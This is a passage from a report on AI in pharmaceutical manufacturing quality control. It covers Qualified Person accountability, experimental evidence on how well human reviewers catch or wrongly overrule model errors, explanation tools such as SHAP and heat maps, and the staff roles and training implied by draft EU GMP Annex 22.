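The objection is that all these benefits are lost if the QP cannot examine what they certify. Suppose a QP signs for 500 batches a year and, over five years, never delays one that the software has passed. Those 2,500 signatures have not directly changed any outcome. If the QP cannot check an important result produced by a neural network, signing makes them the person to blame but does not make the medicine safer.

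The record of 2,500 signatures does not prove this, since staff may have corrected problems knowing that the QP would ask about them. But a firm with no problems to correct, or one whose QP never asked questions, could have the same record.

Relying on a neural network does not by itself make a QP's signature worthless, because QPs have never examined everything themselves. They rely on analysts whose work they did not watch and on audits of factories they may not have visited. Annex 16 even allows QPs to certify several imported batches on the basis of tests on the first, if all come from the same bulk product and the firm documents its justification and verifies the integrity and identity of each batch.

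However, Annex 16 attaches conditions to this reliance. For outside audits, the report must describe the audited areas accurately and in detail. The QP should ensure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and should have access to the documents behind it. A firm could apply the same conditions to a model's test report. The comparison is imperfect because a QP can ask an auditor what they saw but cannot question a neural network in the same way. The people who tested the network can at least explain which samples they used and where it failed.

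*The European Qualified Person* (Stassen, 2025), a review in the PDA Journal, defends the QP's role by arguing that although AI can detect anomalies, recognise trends and make predictions, it "cannot currently replace" the QP's scientific judgement or legal accountability. No gain in accuracy would make a model legally accountable, but better models might eventually match a QP's judgement. The case for the QP would then rest mainly on accountability and independence.

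Stassen, a consultant, recommends that QPs learn enough about AI to oversee it, and sees the human-in-the-loop arrangements in draft Annex 22 as a way to build oversight into AI-supported work. Training helps only if the firm also gives the QP evidence, because an expert who sees only a green tick knows no more about the batch than anyone else. The human-in-the-loop arrangements may help less than Stassen hopes, because the draft's provisions on human decisions do not cover a QP who relies on a fully tested model.

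The existing requirement for detailed knowledge is more useful. If a model's prediction replaces a release test, a QP who knows nothing about the model arguably lacks the knowledge that Annex 16 requires for that step. On this reading, a QP who has no basis for trusting the results would breach the guide by signing, and has grounds to refuse until the firm provides the evidence.

Annex 16 allows QPs to share responsibility under a written agreement, with one confirming specified steps and another certifying the finished batch. A firm could therefore ask a QP who understands the dissolution model to confirm that part of the testing, so not every QP has to become an expert in machine learning. The confirming QP would take responsibility for that part by signing, so the firm would have to give that person access to the model's test data and the authority to refuse to sign.

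## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

A medicines manufacturer that has a person review a model's decisions relies on that person to notice when the model is wrong. Researchers have measured how often reviewers do, though mostly outside medicines manufacturing. Reviewers can accept a wrong result or overrule a correct one. In several experiments the second mistake did more damage, although debates about human oversight tend to focus on the first.

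### Circuit boards at Siemens

The experiment closest to medicines manufacturing took place in 2021 at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, had 48 workers inspect the same 200 photographs of circuit boards within 35 minutes. They averaged 13.8 years of experience. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing component.

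Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and a model's quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to also see a heat map of where the board being inspected differed from a faultless one. Both groups saw the same scores. Workers knew that the model could make mistakes, but not how often.

The published percentages convert into average numbers of boards per worker:

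| | Defective boards accepted (of 28) | Good boards rejected (of 172) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Worker with the score only | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Worker with the score and heat map | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4 percent of the model's wrong results, but also 6.5 percent of its correct ones. Because the model was wrong on five boards and right on 195, they corrected about four errors and introduced about 13.

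Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9 percent of the model's wrong results and 1.4 percent of its correct ones, and 73.1 percent of these workers did better than the model alone. They rejected fewer good boards than the model did but accepted as many defective ones. They caught nearly all the defects it had missed, so they must have let through about two boards that it had correctly flagged. In a medicines factory, the same outcome would save product but would not protect patients any better than the model alone.

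The overruling rates depend on only five model errors, which were the same for every worker, so five different errors could have given quite different rates. The experiment also had no group that worked without the model. The researchers excluded two workers who approved every board, which is the behaviour a firm would worry about, but the main result held with those two included.

They also repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, and heat maps again improved accuracy. No one else seems to have replicated the experiment with factory workers. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) uses a similar circuit-board heat map but studies how well people think they understand it and how much they trust it, not whether they catch errors.

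In a second experiment, Senoner and colleagues asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The model alone made five errors. Radiologists who saw only the model's score made about 14, and those who also saw heat maps made about 10. The group with heat maps overruled slightly fewer of the model's wrong results (50.8 percent, against 57.7 percent). Both groups found 90.4 percent of the lesions, while the model found 71.4 percent, but the radiologists raised many more false alarms than the model did.

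Heat maps may have helped more in the factory because its workers could check them. If a heat map highlights a corner of a circuit board, the worker can compare that corner with a picture of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist can't make the same comparison, because there is no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspicious shadow.

### How review can raise the error rate

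Whether review reduces errors depends on how often the model is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct results the reviewer overrules.

A model that errs in 1 percent of cases would get 100 of 10,000 results wrong. If a reviewer corrected 40 percent of these errors but also overruled 2 percent of the 9,900 correct results, 60 of the original errors would remain and the reviewer would add 198 new ones. The total would be 258, so review would raise the error rate from 1 percent to about 2.6 percent.

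If a model's error rate is e, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but wrongly overrules a share w of its correct results, the final error rate is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. Review therefore reduces errors only if w is below ec/(1 − e).

| Model's error rate | Highest tolerable w if the reviewer corrects 40% of errors | Highest tolerable w if the reviewer corrects 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
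| 1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 22.5% |

Reviewers of an accurate model can therefore make very few mistakes before they make its results worse. If the model errs 1 percent of the time, even a reviewer who corrects every error will lower overall accuracy by overruling more than about 1 percent of the correct results. The model at Siemens erred on 2.5 percent of boards. At that rate, workers who had only the score would have lowered accuracy by overruling more than 2.2 percent of its correct results, and they overruled 6.5 percent.

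Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If the model's 100 errors are all cracked vials it accepted, and the reviewer's 198 are all good vials rejected, then review discards those 198 to keep 40 cracked vials from patients. Most firms should accept that. But reviewers can also release defective units that the model had rejected, as the Siemens workers did. A firm can prevent this by letting reviewers overrule the model only to reject a unit.

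A colleague could also check each disputed result without knowing which decision was the model's and which was the reviewer's. In the example, the reviewer disputes 238 of the 10,000 results. If the colleague upholds 90 percent of the justified corrections and 10 percent of the unjustified ones, the total falls to about 84 errors, fewer than the model makes alone.

Reviewing fewer results can also help. Suppose the 500 results with the lowest confidence scores contain 50 of the 100 errors. The same reviewer, checking only those 500, would correct 20 errors and introduce nine, leaving 89 overall, with a twentieth of the work of checking every result.

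### Automation bias, vigilance and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

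According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The 40 percent correction rate in the example above is therefore not too pessimistic, at least for a difficult judgement.

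Experience seems to help more in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. In 30 readings of those wrongly marked scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times without the AI's marks, but only seven times with them. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 both with and without the marks. The study had too few readers to show that expertise makes people immune to an AI's errors.

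Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention during long, monotonous watching. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that. This decline fits the ECA guide's suggestion that vial inspectors take a break after 30 minutes. The finding applies less clearly to someone who reads three deviation reports a month.

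Even rested reviewers are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looked for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

If the same happens with a model's errors, reviewers will catch a smaller share of them as the model improves. Mixing known errors into the work would test reviewers and, in that case, might also make them look harder, because they would come across errors more often.

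A firm can reduce automation bias by having reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, the kind that a confidence threshold would send to a person. Showing people the model's two candidate answers made them more accurate when the model was right, but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered sub-questions without seeing the model's answers.

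### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

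People and AI together did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments. In identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

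Annex 1 requires automated inspection to be at least as good as manual inspection, so a model that passes is often better than the people who might review it. In the experiments, a human decision-maker made results worse on average under those conditions. Draft Annex 22's arrangement for less thoroughly tested models looks more promising, because the person may well be better than the model. But a firm that has tested the model less also knows less about which of them is better.

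The pooled experiments varied widely, so the average does not predict what will happen in a particular laboratory. In most of them, people made the final decision on every case. Only three experiments divided the task in advance between people and the AI. These showed a small average gain that could easily have been due to chance.

Later studies have had mixed results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but did when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. But a person and a model can agree because they make the same mistake, as can two people reading the same agar plate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude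 that, unless the radiologists' mistakes in using the predictions can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied experts who marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Experts working with an AI typically did not outperform the AI alone at finding individual awakenings, but those who used it as a quality-control step often did better on the total count, which matters more clinically. A firm's conclusion about whether review helps can therefore depend on whether it scores individual detections or total counts.

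Human review has also clearly succeeded in legal work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a series of requirements. Working alone, they were less accurate than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and were more accurate than the AI on most requirements. This task is closer to checking a draft procedure against a list of GMP requirements than to inspecting vials.

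Reviewers can also perform worse when others see how much they rely on a model. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received recommendations from an AI that was 85 percent accurate. When their reliance on it was private, 24.7 percent of them reached that accuracy, compared with 18.5 percent when a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on it. A GMP audit trail also makes reliance visible, so reviewers who want to look diligent may overrule too many correct results.

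### What SHAP, LIME and heat maps show

*Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving operators feature-attribution tools, such as SHAP and LIME, for reviewing a model's output.

SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Suppose a dissolution model predicts 87 percent on average. For one batch, knowing only that the press force was high lowers the prediction to 83 percent. Knowing only that the granules were moist leaves it at 87, and knowing both lowers it to 79. Force accounts for 4 points if SHAP adds it first and 8 if SHAP adds it second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 6 points. Moisture accounts for 0 or 4 points, so SHAP assigns it 2, the rest of the 8-point drop.

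These figures describe the model and may be wrong about the tablets. If the press always runs faster when the force is higher, the model may attribute an effect of speed to force, and the SHAP values will reflect that mistake. If the force sensor were faulty, the explanation would still look plausible. To estimate the effect of one input, SHAP may combine values that never occur together on the real production line, and the model's predictions for those combinations mean little.

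LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. For a deviation report, it might delete different words and measure how the risk rating changes. The resulting explanation holds only for inputs close to that report, and can change with how the software makes the copies. Deleting words can't show the effect of a word the report never contained. A reviewer looking at highlighted words could therefore have missed why the model at Bhandari's client underrated reports that lacked words like "sterile".

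Heat maps do the same for images. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* tells its participants that the circuit-board map shows where the model found an anomaly, but not why or what kind of defect it is. A map can also highlight the right place without reflecting what the model based its decision on. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), papers on industrial inspection overwhelmingly present heat maps without checking whether they do reflect this.

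One way to check a heat map is to cover the highlighted area and see whether the model's score changes more than when an equally large area elsewhere is covered. The test is imperfect because a covered patch is itself unusual, but it can expose a map that has little to do with the model's decision. A firm should do this before showing heat maps to reviewers. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, wrong explanations given with correct AI advice lowered the joint performance of people and AI. People also learned flawed reasoning from these explanations, and it persisted after the AI's help ended.

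### Whether reasons and limits help reviewers

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and suggest a possible reason, which is that most participants never learned whether their decisions were right. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the human and AI together tended to do better (g = 0.3), but the uncertainty range included zero.

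Berger and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared groups with and without it. Still, the idea is plausible and inexpensive to try. A microbiologist who dismisses a speck on an agar plate could later see whether it grew on fresh agar. Reviewers of deviation ratings would learn more slowly, because the true risk may emerge only after an investigation, if at all.

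Explanations can also make people trust a wrong answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays before and after seeing an AI's heat map and verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that visual explanations were not enough for people to recognise when an AI was wrong, but showing the AI's confidence helped somewhat.

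Confidence scores did less well in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people judged whether sentences were factually correct. They tended to rely too much on an AI's verdict when it came with either a confidence score or evidence and reasoning. Showing them two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce this. Perhaps people see no need to check a single persuasive argument until a disagreement gives them something specific to check.

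Telling people about a model's limits looks more promising than explaining each result, though the evidence is thinner. Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, report a benefit when operators control a changing process, a task closer to running a continuous tablet line than most in this research. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a general warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. In a factory, a specific warning such as "This model has not been tested on amber glass" is probably more useful than a general one such as "the model can make mistakes", because an inspector can use it to decide which vials to check more closely.

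### The claim of 25 to 40 percent faster validation

Amin (2026), in *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation*, claims that human-in-the-loop AI can shorten validation cycles by 25 to 40 percent. The claim is about the paperwork for validating computer systems, such as matching each requirement to a test, and not about how quickly a firm can establish a manufacturing process.

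Amin cites a 2019 overview of AI in healthcare for the claim that "early pilots" achieved this saving, but that is hardly evidence about GMP validation. Amin's own pilot is more relevant. It compared 12 validation cycles with AI and 12 without, across two projects, and found an average reduction of 32 percent (95 percent confidence interval 25 to 38 percent). The pilot ran in a test environment on old, anonymised records, and Amin is the paper's only author. The result is preliminary evidence that the software can save time, and Amin acknowledges that it needs confirmation at other sites.

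The time saving is also weak evidence about human oversight, because it comes from comparing people with AI to people without it. The AI saved time by producing drafts, and reviewing them presumably took up some of the time saved.

In the pilot, reviewers' ratings of deviations matched the quality unit's consensus in 90 percent of cases with the AI's help and 82 percent without it, a difference of about ten correct ratings over 120 records. But Amin does not report how many of the AI's errors the reviewers corrected or how often they overruled it when it was right, so the results can't go into the formula above.

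In another test, hiding the SHAP explanations lowered the share of the AI's suggestions that reviewers accepted by 11 percentage points. Amin sees this as a sign that explanations increase confidence. That may be right, but greater confidence would be an improvement only if the additional suggestions reviewers accepted were correct.

### How far results from other sectors carry over

Automation bias is likely to occur in medicines factories, because researchers have found it in very different kinds of work. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* also describes studies of baggage screening and face matching in which people using AI did worse than the AI alone. The size of the effect is much less likely to be the same in factories.

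Experiments usually contain far more problems than routine work does. At Siemens, 14 percent of the boards were defective, which Senoner and colleagues acknowledge is more than workers would normally see. In the mammography experiment, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases to study the effect of high prevalence. Reviewers in a factory may meet one error in hundreds or thousands of results, so they could well miss a larger share of errors than reviewers in experiments do.

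Other differences favour reviewers in a factory. The typical study that Berger and colleagues examined had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice. GMP staff train for their tasks and do them for years, and they can often settle a doubtful result with a physical test. These advantages matter only if the firm gives reviewers time to use them and tells reviewers how their decisions turned out.

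The rate at which reviewers wrongly overrule a correct model probably varies most between tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases. A person checking whether a label says 5 mg or 10 mg should almost never make this kind of mistake. When a person has to judge whether a faint speck is a particle or a bubble, the rate could be much closer to the one in endoscopy.

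A firm can measure both rates on its own product. If reviewers see 100 known model errors and correct 40, the true correction rate is probably between 30 and 50 percent. If they also see 1,000 correct results and overrule 20, the true rate of wrong overrules is probably between 1 and 3 percent. If the model errs in 1 percent of cases, review would introduce more errors than it corrects, even with a correction rate of 50 percent and a wrong-overrule rate of 1 percent. The firm should spread the known errors over several weeks, because seeing 100 in one afternoon would make reviewers more alert than usual.

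## New roles and competences for quality personnel

If a firm measures how many of a model's errors its reviewers catch, someone has to choose known errors, insert them into the reviewers' work without warning, and decide what happens when a reviewer finds too few. Draft Annex 22 assigns some of the work around a model to particular specialists and leaves the firm to assign the rest. It also relies on a few tasks, such as tracking a model's performance from month to month, without assigning them to anyone.

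### The people in the draft annex

Under clause 2.1 of the PIC/S text, process experts, quality assurance, data scientists, IT staff and consultants should cooperate closely, from the choice of algorithm to daily operation. They all need adequate qualifications, defined responsibilities and an appropriate level of access. Later chapters also include staff duties, which the trade article *What Requirements does the new Annex 22 place regarding Personnel?* covers chapter by chapter.

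The 2011 version of Annex 11 lists the process owner, who is responsible for the business process; the system owner, who keeps the computer system available and its data secure; Qualified Persons; and IT. Draft Annex 22 has a similar list but leaves out both owners and the Qualified Person. They keep their existing duties because the new annex adds to Annex 11 rather than replacing it. But a reader of Annex 22 alone would not learn who is responsible for a model once it has passed its tests.

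The process expert has the most to do. This person is responsible for the acceptance criteria and the description of the intended use, including possible faults and biases in the input, and helps write the test plan. If the expert forgets about cracks hidden under a vial's metal cap, all three documents may omit them, and the model can pass without being tested on them. The draft requires approval of each document but does not specify who should approve it. A sensible choice would be someone who can compare the documents with a separate list of defects, for example from past complaints.

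Data scientists appear in clause 2.1 and nowhere else, so the draft gives them no specific task.

### Keeping test data away from developers

A test result means little if the developers could try their models on the test samples beforehand. Suppose a model must find at least 97 of 100 cracked vials to pass. A model with a true detection rate of 93 percent has about a 7 percent chance of passing. If a data scientist can try 20 equally good versions on the same vials, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 79 percent. Real versions tend to miss the same vials, so this chance would be lower in practice, but the firm could still choose a version that passed by luck.

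Under the draft, a firm must record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. If it sets test data aside from a larger pool, it must restrict access to the test data and log who opened or changed it, and the developers must never have had access to it. Clause 6.5 adds that staff who have seen the test data should not help train or validate (tune during development) the same model. If a firm cannot separate staff in this way, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only when paired with a colleague who has not.

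This rule causes the most trouble for process experts. Someone who knows what cracks look like has to label the test vials, and the draft suggests that several experts might verify the labels independently, so all of them will have seen the test data. But clause 2.1 also calls for process experts to help with training, where they might decide whether a mark in a photograph is a crack or a scratch. A firm with four experienced inspectors can assign two to training and two to testing, but a firm with only one needs the paired arrangement.

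In a pairing, the colleague can make sure that no test photographs end up in the training folder, but is less able to stop the expert's memory of the test kit from influencing training. Suppose the expert remembers that the kit contains many hairline cracks near the neck and suggests collecting more of those for training. That might be good advice for the real filling line too, so a colleague who has never seen the kit cannot tell what prompted it. The exception is also hard to reconcile with clause 6.2, under which it is "essential" that developers have never had access to test data split from a pool. The final text should state which clause prevails.

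A small firm can avoid much of this by collecting its test vials after training has ended, which the draft allows. It could also buy a trained model and do only the testing in-house, much as Roche planned to do with its inspection robot.

A failed test makes it harder to keep the data scientist away from the test data, because they will want to see the vials that the model missed. Once they have seen those vials, the test kit is no longer an independent test of the next version. Replacing it is expensive when a kit needs dozens or hundreds of different cracked vials. Whoever looks after the test data could release only a summary, such as "four misses, all near the neck", but even this helps the developers prepare for the same kit. A firm that expects to need more than one attempt should collect a second kit at the start.

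### Using, judging and changing a model

The draft calls for "adequate" qualifications but does not describe them. Which qualifications are adequate depends on whether a person uses a model's results, judges whether the model is good enough, or changes the model.

A user needs to know the model's stated limits. For a vial inspector, these might fit on one page: clear glass only, volumes from 2 to 20 ml, no cloudy liquids, and what to do when the model returns "undecided". An inspector who knows this can notice that amber vials have arrived on the line, or that the model has accepted a vial with an obvious crack. They can accept or reject the vial, refer it to someone else, or stop using the model and report the problem. They sign for the result on that vial but have no basis for signing for the model's accuracy, because one reviewer sees too few of its errors to estimate it.

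Judging a model takes process knowledge and some statistics, but no programming. Suppose a test report gives an accuracy of 98 percent on 1,000 vials. A competent reviewer will ask how many of the vials were cracked. If ten were cracked and the model found seven, its true detection rate for cracks could be between about 35 and 93 percent. The reviewer should also be able to recognise from the heat maps that the model has been reacting to a scratch on the conveyor. They can approve the model for its intended use, narrow that use, or demand more tests. They sign the description of the intended use, the acceptance criteria and the test report.

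Changing a model requires data science skills. A data scientist can detect that photographs of the same vial appear in both the training and the test data, that the model has memorised its training examples, or that a software update has altered how the system resizes images. They decide how to train the model and which settings to use. By signing, they confirm that they followed the procedure and kept a complete record of data and versions, but someone else should approve the model for use.

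Someone who can change a model may not be able to judge it. A data scientist who can rebuild a network may be unable to tell a crack from a scratch, and so unable to tell whether the test labels are right. People who can judge models are probably the hardest to find, because the job combines two subjects that people usually learn separately. A firm can check whether a candidate is ready by giving them old test reports with planted faults.

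### What the training rules require

GMP requirements for trained staff long predate the use of neural networks in medicines manufacturing. The US regulation (21 CFR 211.25) requires each person to have enough education, training and experience, in any combination, for their assigned work. Training must cover the operations that the person performs, and the firm must employ enough qualified people. Under Chapter 2 of the EU's GMP guide, people in responsible positions should have written job descriptions and enough authority to do their jobs, and there should be no gaps in responsibility. The chapter also says that no one should have so many responsibilities that quality may suffer, and that firms should periodically check whether training works in practice. The binding EU regulation for veterinary medicines also covers personnel, according to Mondaq.

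Under these rules, a general online course in machine learning is not enough, because it does not train a microbiologist in the particular operation of checking plates that a machine has flagged. A trial with known errors would show whether the training worked, which a certificate of attendance does not.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act adds a duty of "AI literacy". This duty covers AI systems in general, including a model that detects cracked tablets, even though the Act's rules on high-risk systems probably do not apply to such a model. A manufacturer that uses an AI system is a "deployer", and a manufacturer that builds one for its own use may also be a "provider".

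Lawmakers have recently weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that firms previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy, but now must take measures "to support the development" of it. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Commission had wanted to remove the direct duty on firms altogether, but Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form.

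On a plain reading, a firm could therefore comply with Article 4 by running a suitable course that some of its staff fail. GMP would not let those staff review the results of a critical test. Article 4 is still useful in one respect, because it expressly covers people outside the firm who operate or use AI systems on its behalf, such as contract inspectors. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

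Industry offers more detailed advice. ISPE publishes GAMP (good automated manufacturing practice), a series of guides to computerised systems. In July 2025 it published a 290-page GAMP guide to AI, which costs non-members 1,125 dollars (ISPE, 2025). *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, by the guide's leaders (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025), explains that the guide extends existing roles and introduces new ones. The guide covers how the quality unit supports decisions about AI, and how data scientists and machine-learning engineers can contribute to established roles such as data owner and system owner. It therefore keeps the owner roles that draft Annex 22 leaves out. The guide is voluntary, and several of its 13 core authors work for consultancies or software companies that could profit from the work it recommends.

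Stassen's review in the PDA Journal covers only the Qualified Person (QP). He distinguishes core competences from emerging ones and wants QPs to develop AI literacy. His reasons go beyond AI, since biological and personalised medicines already produce large amounts of data at several sites, which makes traditional oversight harder. The awareness of risks and opportunities that Article 4 promotes would be a start, but it would not help a QP decide whether to sign off on a particular dissolution prediction.

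### Nine roles

The table divides the work among nine roles. One person can hold several of them, as long as the firm keeps test data away from developers.

| Role | Tasks | Competence | Named or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored reviewer | Decides on individual results with a model's advice | Uses the model within its limits and finds known errors at the required rate | Named as "operator" in draft Annex 22 (3.3) |
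| Process expert | Describes the intended use, sets acceptance criteria, helps plan the test | Judges labels, rare variations and test results | Named in draft Annex 22 (3.1, 4.2, 7.2) |
| Model owner | Follows performance and input data, starts investigations, proposes changes | Reads trends by site and product, and knows when to switch the model off | Inferred. Annex 11 names process and system owners |
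| Data scientist | Trains the model and records data and versions | Changes the model, and recognises memorised examples and leaked test data | Named in draft Annex 22 (2.1), without specific tasks |
| Test-data custodian | Stores test data, grants access, counts each use | Manages access and refuses informal requests | Inferred from the access controls in draft Annex 22 (6.2) |
| Quality assurance reviewer | Approves test documents, procedures and model changes | Judges whether the evidence supports the intended use | Quality assurance named in draft Annex 22 (2.1). These tasks inferred from the quality unit's existing duties |
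| Qualified Person | Certifies batches, including those that depend on a model | Knows the evidence behind any prediction that replaces a test | Named in EU law. The knowledge of models inferred |
| Supplier's expert | Provides training and test records, announces changes | Explains what the model learned from and where it failed | Inferred. Draft Annex 22 (2.2) and the GAMP guide cover suppliers as firms |
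| Inspector | Examines the firm's evidence and questions its staff | Knows which records should exist and notices when one is missing | Named in EU law. The knowledge of models inferred |

The model owner is probably the most important of the inferred roles. The client described in Pharmaceutical Online might have found the error in its deviation tool sooner if a model owner had been scheduled to compare the tool's ratings across sites.

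Inspectors may ask about this role even without a new rule. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026), a webinar announcement, lists "who holds authority for model changes" as a question a factory may face. The law firm argues that existing GMP rules are flexible enough to accommodate AI. If so, a manufacturer can't use Annex 22's draft status to justify leaving that authority unassigned.

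The model's owner should know the process well, so they should probably come from the department that uses the model. But a production manager with a delivery deadline may hesitate to switch it off. Quality assurance should therefore see the same trends and have the authority to stop the model independently.

Access rights should depend on people's roles. Romero-Obon and colleagues recommend that only people with the necessary expertise be able to review or override a model's results, and that the system log each override. The rights also need to differ between those people. For example, a reviewer needs permission to overrule one result, but not to change the confidence threshold, because that affects every result. The model owner can also use the log to compare reviewers. If one reviewer overrules the model on 1 percent of vials and a colleague on 8 percent, at least one of them probably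 needs more training.

### New posts or more training

Surveys suggest a shortage of skills but don't specify which ones. EMA reports that ISPE presented a 2022 survey with more than 400 anonymous responses from 57 countries. Most companies were still beginning their digital transformation, and the internal obstacles included shortages of skills, basic technology, staff and other resources. The survey's ten questions covered digital technology in general, so the results can't show whether companies lacked data scientists or people able to judge a model.

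Other figures are weaker. Stockton and colleagues cite an estimate that 80 percent of AI projects fail, and list the need for AI literacy among several challenges behind failed projects in their industry. They do not say how many failures each challenge caused. Romero-Obon and colleagues report that 35 percent of companies are testing or using AI for ongoing process verification, the routine monitoring of a validated process, while 65 percent use traditional methods and 20 percent have no formal system. These figures add up to 120 percent, so the groups must overlap. Their sources include a Forbes article and a trade magazine.

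A firm can estimate its staffing needs from the number of models it runs. Suppose a model owner spends four hours a month on each model, studying trends and following up anomalies. Five models would take 20 hours a month, which an experienced process engineer could fit into an existing job if relieved of other work. Sixty models would take 240 hours, or about one and a half full-time posts. Chapter 2's warning about overloading one person applies well before a firm reaches 60 models.

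Most of the roles suit existing staff, because it takes years to learn what an unusual colony looks like or how a tablet press behaves as it wears. Quality control staff who validate test methods already work with accuracy, repeatability and confidence intervals, so they should be able to learn the statistics needed to judge a classifier. The main exception is the data scientist. A few weeks of training won't turn a microbiologist into one, and a firm with two or three models may do better to hire a contractor or share a specialist between sites. A shared specialist could also compare results across sites.

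Long experience of the manual task is not enough to prepare someone to review a model's decisions. At Siemens, experienced circuit-board inspectors who were given a model's score made more errors than the model made alone. Reviewers should therefore also practise with the model itself during training, on cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong, and be told afterwards which were which.

Simulation can help train operators where real errors are rare or dangerous. According to EMA, RCPE tested its digital platform for virtual training of operators on the continuous tablet line, but the agency's report includes no results. An operator who might see a blocked feeder twice a year in normal work could practise on ten in an afternoon. Operators could also practise on false alarms, so that they learn to check the probe before concluding that the powder is at fault.

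Firms should start this training early. At the October 2023 meeting, ISPE's lessons from earlier projects included educating and involving the whole project team from the start, and precise communication between specialists. Both take less effort than resolving a misunderstanding discovered at the final test, such as the data scientist and the process expert having meant different things by "defect".

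### Suppliers and inspectors

A manufacturer can leave the training and testing of a model to its supplier, but clause 2.2 of draft Annex 22 still requires the manufacturer to have the documentation and review it. The supplier's expert knows which plates or vials the model learned from, while the manufacturer's process expert knows which moulds grow in the factory or which glass has just been ordered. They need to work together to tell whether the training data match the factory.

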